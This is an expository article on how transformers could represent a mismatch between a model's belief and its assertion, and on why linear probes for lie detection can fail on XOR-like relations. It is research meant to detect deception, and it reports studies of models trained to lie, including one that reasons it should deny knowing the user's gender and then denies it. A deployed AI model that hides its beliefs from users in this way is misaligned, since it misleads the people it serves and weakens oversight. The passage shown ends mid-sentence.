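# How neural networks could linearly represent a mismatch between belief and output

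## What is a relation between two internal states, and why is honesty one?

A relation between two internal states of a neural network is a fact about how they compare, such as whether they agree or which is larger, and it can't be determined from either state alone. Honesty in a language model is a relation because a lie involves a mismatch between the model's output and its belief. The output "the pharmacy is open today" is honest if the model believes the pharmacy is open and dishonest if it believes the pharmacy is closed.

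Researchers often try to detect lies inside a model with linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one pattern in one snapshot of the network's activity. A mismatch between the model's belief and its output may not produce such a pattern. Even when a probe succeeds, the network may not have compared the two, since the researcher's choice of examples may explain the success just as well.

### Inside a transformer

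A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers for each one. These numbers are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once training ends. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same design. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the arithmetic of one layer. At each token position sits a vector x, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions:

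x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention brings in information from earlier token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) applies a non-linear function to the vector at each position separately.

Since both blocks only add, the vector deep in the network is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the blocks have added so far. (This leaves out some rescaling steps, as Zhang and colleagues do.) One layer can add information about whether the pharmacy is open, another can add information about what the answer will be, and both end up in the same sum. If they are at different positions, such as the word "pharmacy" and the end of the reply, attention has to bring them together before any MLP can compare them.

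### Directions and probes

Each activation vector in a large model's residual stream has thousands of entries, so it is a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular mix of the entries. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "feature" for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure or change in those vectors. The classic example of a feature as a direction is gender in older word models, where the vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed gender vector.

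A linear probe tests for such a direction. The researcher collects activation vectors, labels each one yes or no, and fits weights w and a threshold θ so that the probe answers yes when

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d > θ.

The network stays frozen throughout. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the answer from more basic features, and its success would then be evidence about the classifier rather than the network.

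The general idea that features are directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and its popular form comes from Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022). Lee and colleagues complain, fairly, that the hypothesis is hard to test as it stands. If it covers all features, it is false: language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If it covers only some features, no counterexample can touch it, because one can always reply that the awkward feature was not among the "some". Their repair is to make the claim about one feature at a time and to name four things: the model M, the location l inside it, the feature f, and the evaluation distribution D, which is the population of inputs on which one checks. The feature f is linearly represented at l in M over D if there are a matrix W and an offset c such that

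E over inputs u from D of [ loss( W h(u) + c, f(u) ) ] ≤ ε,

where h(u) is the activation vector at l for the input u, and ε is a stated tolerance. For a yes-or-no feature and a loss that counts errors, this only means that some linear probe is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.

The choice of f can greatly affect how well a linear probe works. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for white stones against black ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Whose stone it is depends on the relation between the stone's colour and the player whose turn it is, and this relation was much easier to decode linearly than the colour itself. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes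 to find a mismatch between belief and assertion, but the comparison is limited. A network that predicts Othello moves needs to track whose stones are whose at every turn, and a language model may have no comparable need to register that its output contradicts its belief.

### Belief, assertion and mismatch

Let p be the proposition that the pharmacy is open today. The belief state, b, is the internal activity that tracks whether the model takes p to be true. The assertion, s, is the claim about p in the model's output, or the internal activity that carries that claim. The mismatch, m, is the relation that holds when b and s disagree. If b and s are each 1 for "open" and 0 for "closed", then m = b XOR s, where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of b and s is 1, and 0 otherwise.

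| | Asserts "open" (s = 1) | Asserts "closed" (s = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it to be open (b = 1) | match, m = 0 | mismatch, m = 1 |
| Takes it to be closed (b = 0) | mismatch, m = 1 | match, m = 0 |

Every row and every column holds one match and one mismatch. If the four cells are equally common, someone who knows only b or only s can predict m no better than chance. No threshold on a weighted sum of b and s classifies all four cells correctly. A mismatch feature would be a direction in activation space that represents m, in addition to the directions for b and s.

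A four-cell design includes all four combinations of belief and output. With fewer combinations, a probe can predict m, whether the two mismatch, without comparing them. Suppose a researcher asks only about pharmacies that the model believes are open. Every "closed" answer is then a mismatch and every "open" answer a match, so a probe that detects only the word "closed" gets a perfect score.

Lying requires intent as well as mismatch. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement S that differs from the belief B and is made with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S. An actor can say lines he doesn't believe without intending anyone else to believe them. The benchmark addresses intent by using scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead somebody, but it doesn't check for intent separately. It also separates out evasive replies and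 propositions on which a model has no consistent view. In those cases m has no value, so the XOR table is an idealisation that fits only when both the belief and the assertion are definite.

### How researchers decide what a model believes

Nobody can yet read b off a network with confidence, so in practice researchers infer the label for b from behaviour. Ren and colleagues ask a model about the same proposition three times without pressure, add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one, and credit the model with a belief only if its answers are consistent. They check for consistency because a belief should affect the answers to more than one question. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, for example, should also send a traveller to Paris who asks the way to the capital. A second language model classifies the replies. On 150 examples that the researchers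 labelled by hand, the automated verdict on lying agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time, so perhaps one verdict in seven was wrong even before any probe was used.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a model's default belief as the stance that the ordinary helpful assistant states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To find it, they sample five answers to each question, with some randomness. Language models can also play roles. A model instructed to play a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer denies that the Earth travels around the Sun, and it is unclear whether the model believes this during that conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues define lying relative to the assistant's belief, so they count the denial as a lie either way. They chose this definition for a practical reason, which is that users receive the same falsehood whatever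 happens inside the model.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a stricter definition, which requires the model to know that it is lying in the same context in which it lies. They accept that a role-play prompt may lead a model to adopt the false view sincerely, and then it is not lying. The same transcript can therefore get m = 1 under one definition and m = 0 under the other. The default belief makes good sense for monitoring what users are exposed to. The stricter definition is better for asking whether a network compares its belief with its words, because the network cannot make that comparison if the belief is not active during the conversation.

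Extra training raises a similar problem. A model trained on further examples to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex, with no internal sense that it is false. The claim is not a lie in either case. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide some behaviour, and for most of them found limited evidence that the hidden belief existed. Their own models give better evidence because they reason in writing before they answer. One of them learned to treat its user as a woman. When the user asks for a French sentence about a trip to the bakery, the model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses the feminine form "allée". When the user asks directly about their gender, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denies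 it.

Even this method is circular, as Cooney and colleagues point out. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a kind of lie detection, so any test set built this way contains only lies that somebody can detect in another way.

### Where the truth comes in

Nothing so far has depended on whether the pharmacy is in fact open. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate two standards that everyday speech runs together. An answer is truthful if it matches the world. It is honest if it reports the agent's own best guess: the answer y to a question about Y is honest when

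Pr_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative y′, where Pr_A stands for the probabilities in the agent's own picture of the world. The real value of Y does not appear in this condition. An agent with poor information can therefore always be honest, though it cannot always be truthful.

With the belief held at "open", the cases look like this:

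| Model asserts | In fact | m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 0 | honest and truthful |
| open | closed | 0 | sincere error |
| closed | open | 1 | ordinary lie |
| closed | closed | 1 | lie that happens to be true |

Philosophers have an old example of the case in the last row. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) calls it an "erroneous lie" and illustrates it with Sartre's story *The Wall* (1939). In the paper's retelling, Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Spanish Civil War, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house. To mislead his interrogators, Pablo says that Ramon is at the cemetery. Ramon is in fact there, and they kill him. Pablo's statement was true, but he was lying because he believed it was false.

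A detector of falsehood and a detector of mismatch give different answers only on sincere errors, where the model believes the false statement it makes, and true lies, where it disbelieves the true statement it makes. Common ways of building datasets remove both cases. Von Klinski and colleagues discard every question on which the ordinary assistant gets the facts wrong. For their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. These filters are reasonable, because a correct and stable answer is decent evidence of belief. But once every belief in a dataset is correct, an assertion is false exactly when it disagrees with the belief, so we can't tell from a probe's score on that dataset whether it detects falsehood or mismatch.

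Honesty will not become easier to distinguish from truthfulness as models become more capable. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, for an agent in a position to guess correctly, there is a level of capability beyond which its honest answers are exactly its truthful ones. Sincere errors get rarer as models improve, so researchers will have to search for them or create them. Honesty and accuracy are still different. Among 27 models from early 2025 or before, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy correlated strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60).

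### Decodable, computed, used

The claim that a network "represents" its own dishonesty could mean any of three things. The mismatch m is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations on some stated dataset. It is computed, which is a stronger claim, if some part of the network takes in the belief b and the output s and produces a signal that depends on whether they agree. It is used if later processing depends on that signal, so that altering the signal changes the network's output in the way that a changed m should.

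Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, meaning that a feature becomes linearly decodable, from its use, and they find that the literature often conflates the two. For many features, those two claims are enough. A relation also needs a claim between them, that the network compares b and s, because a probe can find m where no part of the network has made that comparison. The probe that learned the word "closed" is one example. Von Klinski and colleagues note another, in which the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) is enough to predict the label in the training data of several lie detectors. A classifier that receives b and s separately and can combine them can also make the comparison itself. Conversely, a network might compare b and s but store the result in a form that no linear probe picks up, as with the circle of weekdays.

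To get beyond decoding, researchers have to interfere with the network. Patching replaces some of a model's internal activity in one run with activity from another run, and the researcher observes what changes. Ablation removes activity by setting it to zero or to an average value. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known use of patching by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022). Meng's team gave a model a sentence about the Space Needle and added random noise to the name, which made the model much less likely to supply "Seattle". They then put the clean activations back, one location at a time. The locations where this made "Seattle" likely again were the ones that carried the information.

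A mismatch is harder to isolate than the location of a tower. The mismatch m depends on both the belief b and the assertion s, so an intervention that flips b but not s also flips m. If the model's behaviour then changes, the cause may be the new belief rather than m.

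## Why can a linear probe not read a mismatch from belief and assertion alone?

Suppose a model's activations have one direction for the belief b and another for the assertion s, and hold nothing else about the pharmacy. Linear probes can find the belief and the assertion, but not the mismatch m. More data won't help, because the obstacle is geometric.

### Four corners of a square

Plot the four combinations as the corners of a square, with b across and s up. The two matches, (0, 0) and (1, 1), are at opposite ends of one diagonal, and the two mismatches, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at opposite ends of the other. A linear probe draws a straight line across the square and answers "mismatch" on one side of it. To get all four corners right, its weights w_b and w_s and its threshold θ would have to satisfy

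0 ≤ θ (believes closed, says closed)

w_b + w_s ≤ θ (believes open, says open)

w_b > θ (believes open, says closed)

w_s > θ (believes closed, says open).

Adding the last two lines gives w_b + w_s > 2θ. The first line makes θ zero or positive, so 2θ is at least θ, and w_b + w_s must be greater than θ. This contradicts the second line, so no such weights exist. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a proof of this kind and credits the result to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert (1969). Their result concerns the perceptron, an early neural network whose single layer does the same arithmetic as a linear probe, and doesn't limit networks with more layers.

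A real probe receives thousands of numbers rather than two, but this doesn't help it. If the belief adds a vector u to the activations and the assertion adds a vector v, the activation vector is h = h₀ + b u + s v, and the four cells obey

h(1, 1) + h(0, 0) = h(1, 0) + h(0, 1).

The four points form a parallelogram, with the two matches at opposite corners. Any weighted sum of their coordinates therefore has the same total over the two matches as over the two mismatches, however many dimensions the space has. If both mismatches score above the threshold, at least one match does too.

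A linear probe on b and s can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations of belief and assertion. For example, the rule "answer mismatch if b + s > ½" fails only when the model believes the pharmacy is open and says so. If the four combinations are equally common, the probe's maximum accuracy is therefore 75%. More generally, the maximum is one minus the share of the rarest combination, because some line misclassifies only that combination. If one combination makes up only 2% of the examples, a probe can score 98% with no access to m.

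Fitted probes will usually do worse than 75% on balanced data. To see why, write +1 for "open" and −1 for "closed", so that the product bs is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Over four equally common cells, b averages zero, s averages zero and so does bs. The product of bs with b is just s (since b² = 1), which averages zero, so bs is uncorrelated with b, and by the same argument with s. A least-squares probe picks the weights that minimise the average squared error, which here comes to

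average of (bs − w₀ − w_b b − w_s s)² = 1 + w₀² + w_b² + w_s².

The minimum is at zero for all three weights, so the probe gives every input the same score and does no better than chance. Logistic regression, a common way to fit probes, also gives zero weights. An accuracy well above 75% on balanced cells would mean that the activations contain more than the sum of a belief part and an assertion part.

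*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) shows the same failure on images of handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether the digits in an example add up to an odd number. With one digit per example, linear models do almost as well as a network with one hidden layer. With three digits, the answer is the XOR of three odd-or-even values, and the linear models barely beat chance while the network reaches almost 80% accuracy.

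### A third coordinate

Give the probe the product bs as an extra number and the difficulty disappears.

| Cell | b | s | bs |
|---|---|---|---|
| believes open, says open | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| believes closed, says closed | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| believes open, says closed | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| believes closed, says open | −1 | +1 | −1 |

In three dimensions these points are four alternate corners of a cube. Both matches are at height +1 and both mismatches are at height −1, so the horizontal plane at height 0 separates them, and the probe needs only the third coordinate.

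That coordinate doesn't have to be the product itself. Go back to 0 and 1, and suppose that the network has a feature for "takes the pharmacy to be open and says so", which is b AND s. Then

m = b + s − 2 (b AND s),

which is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can read m from those three features. Indeed, once the four points no longer lie in one plane, a linear probe can read any yes-or-no function of b and s. A successful probe on balanced cells therefore shows that the activations depend on b and s jointly. It doesn't show that the network has a feature for mismatch in particular.

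The same geometry appears in brains. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a navigation task in which the rewarded direction is the XOR of two cues. A linear decoder can read that direction from cells that respond to the combination of cues, which supply the third coordinate, but not from cells that respond to only one cue. The geometry doesn't guarantee that a transformer will compute such a coordinate, and how it could do so is a separate question.

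### Degrees of belief

Beliefs and assertions both come in degrees. In *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) imagine a weatherman whose forecasting system gives a 70% chance of sun. They see nothing particularly wrong with him saying without qualification that it will be sunny. But if he announces rain to keep the golf course empty, they count this as a partial lie, because he thinks rain is less likely than not. In a similar case from Marsili, Kermit tells Elmo that there are cookies in the jar but gives this a probability of only 0.25.

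Let b now be the speaker's credence in p, the probability they give it, and let s run from 0 for a flat denial to 1 for a flat assertion. The natural measure of mismatch is |b − s|. The weatherman's flat "sunny" scores |0.7 − 1| = 0.3, his flat "rain" scores |0.7 − 0| = 0.7, and Kermit scores 0.75. When b and s are each 0 or 1, |b − s| is XOR, so no weighted sum of b and s can equal it. If b and s are independent and each is distributed symmetrically around ½, |b − s| is also uncorrelated with both, and the least-squares probe again learns zero weights.

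Only the absolute value prevents a linear probe from reading the mismatch |s − b|, where s is the degree of assertion and b is the degree of belief. *Gradual Lies* (Jung, 2026) defines the degree of a lie as s − b, without the absolute value, so "I swear" makes a lie worse and "I think" makes it milder. This difference is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1, so a linear probe can read it. The probe can therefore detect that a speaker claims more than he believes, but it can't detect both overclaiming and underclaiming with one threshold.

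Ji, Yu and colleagues used a one-sided mismatch of this sort in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025). They found a direction for the doubt a model expresses in words, and adding it to the activations made the answers more hesitant. They measured the model's actual uncertainty separately, by sampling several answers and checking how far their meanings varied. For Llama 3.1, the two kinds of uncertainty correlated at 0.59 on one set of trivia questions and only 0.05 on another. They then used a logistic regression on both to predict which answers were hallucinations. On the second set, it ranked a hallucination above a non-hallucination about 76% of the time, against 71% for actual uncertainty alone, but on the first set the gain was only half a percentage point. A linear classifier suits this task because the dangerous answers all combine high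 actual uncertainty with low expressed uncertainty.

Detecting excessive hedging as well brings the absolute value back. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) defines the faithfulness of a response as

1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over the claims in it, where a decisiveness of 0 means a fully hedged claim rather than a denial. Models do poorly on this. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the measure that corrects for how confident each model tends to be, and 0.5 is the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. So graded mismatch is common, and much of it is probably poor calibration rather than lying.

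### More than two answers

Many assertions concern questions with more than two possible answers. For example, a model may believe that a museum is in Paris but assert that it is in Lyon. Let the vector x encode the city it believes and y the city it asserts. A mismatch means that x and y encode different cities. A linear probe on the two vectors gives a score that is the sum of two terms, one that depends only on the believed city and one that depends only on the asserted city.

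For any two cities, such as Paris and Lyon, there are four combinations of belief and assertion, and a score that adds a belief term and an assertion term classifies at most three of them correctly. If matches and mismatches are equally common, and each kind is spread evenly over the cities, averaging over all pairs of cities shows that accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however many cities there are. If instead all combinations of belief and assertion are equally common, accuracy is misleading because most combinations are mismatches. With ten cities, nine in ten are, so a probe that always answers "mismatch" scores 90%.

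The repair also carries over. If x and y use the same code and every city's vector has length r, the squared distance between them is

‖x − y‖² = 2r² − 2 x · y,

so a threshold on the dot product x · y separates matches from mismatches. The dot product is a sum of products, one for each entry of the vectors, and it does the work that bs did for two answers. Numbers behave like degrees of belief: "the stated price is higher than the believed price" can be linear in the two prices, while "the stated price is different" is not.

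### When one variable never changes

This problem does not show up in a one-sided dataset, like the one with only pharmacies that the model believes are open. There b is always 1, so m = 1 − s, and only two corners of the square remain, which a line can always separate. A probe that reads only the assertion gets a perfect score in training, but it is right exactly when the model believes p. It therefore gets 0% on a test set where the model disbelieves every proposition. On a mixed set, its accuracy equals the share of propositions that the model believes, so it scores 90% if the model believes nine in ten. Similarly, if every reply in the dataset asserts p, then m = 1 − b, and a probe for belief can be mistaken for a probe for mismatch.

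Even if the network has a genuine mismatch feature m, such a probe may not find it. When the probe is trained on one side only, m and s both fit the labels perfectly, and the fitting method may favour s. In the small artificial network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), reading out the XOR of two inputs takes considerably larger weights than reading out one input. Probe-fitting methods usually penalise large weights, so they tend to pick the simpler feature, even when the researcher is looking for m.

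Negation gives a real example of the collapse. The truth of "the city of Turin is not in Italy" depends on whether the city is in the country and whether the sentence contains "not", and changing either one alone reverses it. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested a probe trained only on simple sentences without "not", first in base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction. On negated sentences, the probe scored false statements higher than true ones on average. The gap between true and false scores in standard deviations, d′, was −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. The probe's direction had encoded whether the city is in the country and ignored the negation. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, d′ was +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus.

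A similar change happens between the layers of a single network. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a direction that classifies affirmative sentences correctly and negated ones backwards explains about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, while a direction that works on both explains about 10%. By the middle layers, the direction that works on both explains more. So language models can compute an XOR and represent it as a direction, at least for negation, which is very common in text. It is much less clear whether they do this for their own lies.

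A researcher could also avoid the problem by using two probes. *Truth is Universal* (2024) considers applying separate linear classifiers to affirmative and negated sentences, but prefers another description because models don't put every sentence in one group or the other. The same method would work for honesty if the researcher read the belief first and then used it to set the sign of the assertion probe, but the researcher's procedure would then be making the comparison instead of the network.

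### Which variables does the network encode?

Mismatch is a non-linear function of belief and assertion, but XOR is symmetric, so each of the three variables is a non-linear function of the other two. If m = b XOR s, then s = b XOR m and b = s XOR m. If a network had directions for only belief (b) and mismatch (m), a linear probe could not read the assertion (s) from them.

This is what happened with the Othello network, where linear probes did well on "my stone" and poorly on colour. A stone's colour depends on whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, in the same XOR pattern. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that non-linear probes could read colour with nearly 99% accuracy, since they can work it out from "mine" and "yours". The linear probes scored 75% on colour, but this is not the XOR ceiling,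 because they also had to recognise empty squares. The network was evidently using the "mine" and "yours" variables, because when Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations along those directions to flip a stone, the predicted moves fitted the altered board with 0.10 errors on average, against 2.72 with no intervention.

Linearity depends on more than how one describes the activations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, set out which changes of description leave a linear readout intact. If every activation h becomes Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed shift, a probe with weights w still works once w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw and its threshold is adjusted. Rotating, stretching and shifting the square therefore can't make its diagonals linearly separable. Getting from b and s to b and m takes a non-linear step, which either the network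 or the researcher must perform.

Suppose that a network encodes whether the sentence just asserted is false according to what the model believes. The mismatch m is trivially linear in this variable because the two are identical. But to compute the variable, the network must compare the sentence's claim with its belief about that same claim, which is the comparison in question. Jung's subtraction implicitly includes the same step because it uses the speaker's belief in the asserted proposition. For a flat answer about the pharmacy, this belief is b if the answer is "open" and 1 − b if it is "closed".

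Whether a statement is false according to the model's own beliefs is easier to find than m and easy to confuse with it. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) uses the word "lying" for a linear signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and explicitly makes no claim about intent. The signal's direction is found by contrasting true and false factual statements in the prompt. A model could form such a signal while reading someone else's mistake.

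Role-play and quotation can separate false words from dishonest ones. A model that plays a Ptolemaic astronomer produces false words, but whether it is lying depends on how lying is defined. Quotation is a clearer test. "Ptolemy taught that the Sun circles the Earth" is honest, even though it contains a clause that the model takes to be false. "Copernicus was wrong to say that the Earth circles the Sun" is dishonest, although the model takes the clause about the Earth to be true. A direction for m should respond only to the second sentence, while a direction for false clauses would respond only to the first.

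## How could a transformer compute the mismatch and store it as a direction?

On balanced data, a linear probe can read the mismatch m only if the network has already combined the belief b and the assertion s non-linearly. The non-linear parts of a transformer are the MLP, attention, and the normalisation steps that rescale vectors. Each can compute m with a simple mechanism, but they differ in where the result ends up. A probe on the residual stream can find m only if a component has written it there.

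### Two neurons are enough

An ordinary MLP layer, in the notation of *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024), consists of two linear steps with an activation function between them. In the first step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector. The activation function then bends that number. The simplest one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In the second step, each neuron adds its own fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation. If neuron i has input weights w_i, a constant c_i and an output vector d_i, the layer computes

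MLP(x) = sum over i of ReLU(w_i · x + c_i) d_i.

With b and s each 0 or 1, there are two easy ways to get the mismatch:

|b − s| = ReLU(b − s) + ReLU(s − b)

b XOR s = b + s − 2 ReLU(b + s − 1).

| Cell | ReLU(b − s) | ReLU(s − b) | \|b − s\| | ReLU(b + s − 1) | b + s − 2 ReLU(b + s − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| believes open, says open | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| believes closed, says closed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
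| believes open, says closed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| believes closed, says open | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To see how the result becomes a direction, take a residual stream with only three entries. Let the belief add (1, 0, 0) when b = 1, and let the assertion add (0, 1, 0) when s = 1. A neuron with input weights (1, −1, 0) then computes ReLU(b − s), and one with input weights (−1, 1, 0) computes ReLU(s − b). Give both neurons the output vector (0, 0, 1). If the model believes the pharmacy is open and says it is closed, the vector coming in is (1, 0, 0), the first neuron is active, and the layer adds (0, 0, 1). Afterwards the four cells are

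(1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) for the matches,

(1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) for the mismatches.

The matches now add up to (1, 1, 0) and the mismatches to (1, 1, 2), so the four points no longer form a parallelogram. A probe with weights (0, 0, 1) and a threshold of ½ reads m. The first two entries still hold the belief and the assertion, and m stays in the third unless a later block overwrites it.

The directions for belief and assertion don't have to be perpendicular. If the assertion added (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead, the input weights (1, −2, 0) would still give b − s, though they have to be larger because the directions overlap.

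The XOR formula needs only one neuron, which computes b AND s, because b and s are already in the stream. A probe can read m from b, s and b AND s together, but none of the three is m by itself. A researcher who ablated the new direction, thinking it was the mismatch feature, would actually remove "believes open and says open". To store m on its own direction, the layer must also write b + s to that direction, which takes one more neuron.

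The two formulas also differ on hedged statements. The second, the XOR formula, equals 1 − |b + s − 1|, which agrees with |b − s| whenever the assertion is a flat yes or no. But if a forecaster thinks rain is 50% likely and says so, then b = s = ½. In that case |b − s| is 0, as it should be for an honest speaker, while the XOR formula gives 1, its maximum. Researchers can't tell from a dataset of flat answers which formula a network has learned.

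For questions with several possible answers, the layer can use one neuron per answer. Let x_k be 1 if the model believes that the museum is in city k, and y_k be 1 if it outputs city k. The sum of ReLU(x_k − y_k) over the cities is then 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. A question with ten possible cities needs only ten neurons, but a layer that compared every pair of its features this way would soon run out of neurons.

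Most current models use smoother functions than the ReLU. A common one is SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. With SiLU, the two-neuron comparison gives 0.46 on both mismatches and 0 on both matches, so a threshold still separates them.

### Layers that multiply

Most current language models have a gated MLP, which takes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them together. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, writes it as

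W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and W_down applies the output weights. This gives the network a direct way to the product bs, with b and s written as +1 or −1 again.

Let one gated unit read b through its gate and s through its other input. Its activation is SiLU(b) × s. Since SiLU(1) = 0.73 and SiLU(−1) = −0.27, this equals

0.23 s + 0.5 bs.

So the output of one unit contains the product bs plus a small multiple of the assertion s, which a linear probe can subtract if it can also read s. A second unit with the signs of both inputs reversed outputs −0.23 s + 0.5 bs, and the two outputs add up to exactly bs.

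A bilinear MLP leaves out the activation function and simply multiplies, so a single unit computes bs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, report that such layers perform competitively, and they exploit a property that gated layers lack. One can write a bilinear layer as a three-way table of weights, which gives the effect of each pair of inputs on each output. Researchers could then look for the comparison in the weights themselves, without running the model on any lies. Pearce and colleagues break the table for an output into a sum of squares, and the identity

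bs = ¼ (b + s)² − ¼ (b − s)²

gives the pattern to look for: one positive and one negative square of equal size. Unfortunately, the models whose honesty people most want to check don't have such layers. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), gated MLPs remain the default in deployed language models, and anyone who wants a bilinear one has to train it from scratch.

### Why an attention score is not a stored fact

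When the belief and the assertion are at different token positions, either attention or a later MLP can compare them.

An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For the current position i and each position j up to and including i, a head computes a score

h_iᵀ W h_j,

where h_i and h_j are the activation vectors at the two positions and W is a matrix of learned weights. The score is a weighted sum of products, one for each pair of entries. If W picks out the assertion at i and the belief at j, the score is proportional to bs. If W lines up the codes for cities, it is the dot product x · y, which compares all ten cities in one step. A head can do this with a small part of each vector. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, find that high scores arise when features at the two positions align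 in subspaces of few dimensions.

The score never enters the residual stream, however. The head turns its scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by a function called softmax:

a_ij = exp(score_ij) / sum over k of exp(score_ik).

It then uses those weights to sum the positions' values. The value at position j is V h_j, where V is another learned matrix. Later layers receive only this weighted sum.

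Suppose the head can attend to only two positions. The belief position has a score of 2bs, and the start of the text has a score of 0 and a value of zero. The belief position gets a weight of e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 on a match and e⁻² / (e⁻² + 1) = 0.12 on a mismatch. The head's output then depends on the value at the belief position. The table shows two possibilities for this value, a fixed vector d and the belief written along d.

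| b | s | Weight | Written if the value is d | Written if the value is b d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.88 | 0.88 d | 0.88 d |
| −1 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.88 d | −0.88 d |
| +1 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 d | 0.12 d |
| −1 | +1 | 0.12 | 0.12 d | −0.12 d |

A threshold of 0.5 along d separates the matches from the mismatches when the value is fixed, but not when it is b d. With b d, the head writes 0.5 b + 0.38 s along d in all four cells, which is a weighted sum of belief and assertion. The head has compared the two, but multiplying the comparison bs by b gives back s, so no bs term remains in the output. A later MLP could still recover the comparison by taking the absolute value of what the head wrote, which is 0.88 for a match and 0.12 for a mismatch.

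So a researcher who finds a head whose attention weights follow m still has to check what the head writes before counting it as evidence of a mismatch feature. The weights can also mislead because all positions share a fixed total of attention. If a third position has a score of 5, the belief position gets about 5% of the attention on a match and less than 0.1% on a mismatch. The comparison at the belief position is the same as before, but little of it reaches the head's output.

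In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to complete both steps. They asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether the colour of a banana is yellow, then broke each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position. In what they call concordance heads, "yellow" at one position and "banana" at the other raised the score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. In discordance heads, these effects were reversed. The weights are consistent with this account, since the eigenvalues of W, which would all be positive if W only measured similarity, tend to be positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads.

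The value path then turned the attention into a signal later layers could use, feeding a feature for plausible properties in the yellow case and a feature for discordant statements in the red case. When Kamath and colleagues weakened "yellow" and strengthened "red" in the input to the attention scores, attention shifted from one set of heads to the other and the model's answer changed from yes to no. They couldn't work out exactly which information the value path uses. Because the statement about the banana came from the user, these heads compare a text with the model's knowledge, and the experiment didn't require the model to compare its own assertion with its belief.

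### A design built on comparison

The difference between a fixed value and an informative one is the idea behind the Abstractor, a transformer module that Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and Relational Cross-Attention*, designed for tasks about relations. They represent a relation between two objects x and y as an inner product (another name for the dot product) of two learned encodings,

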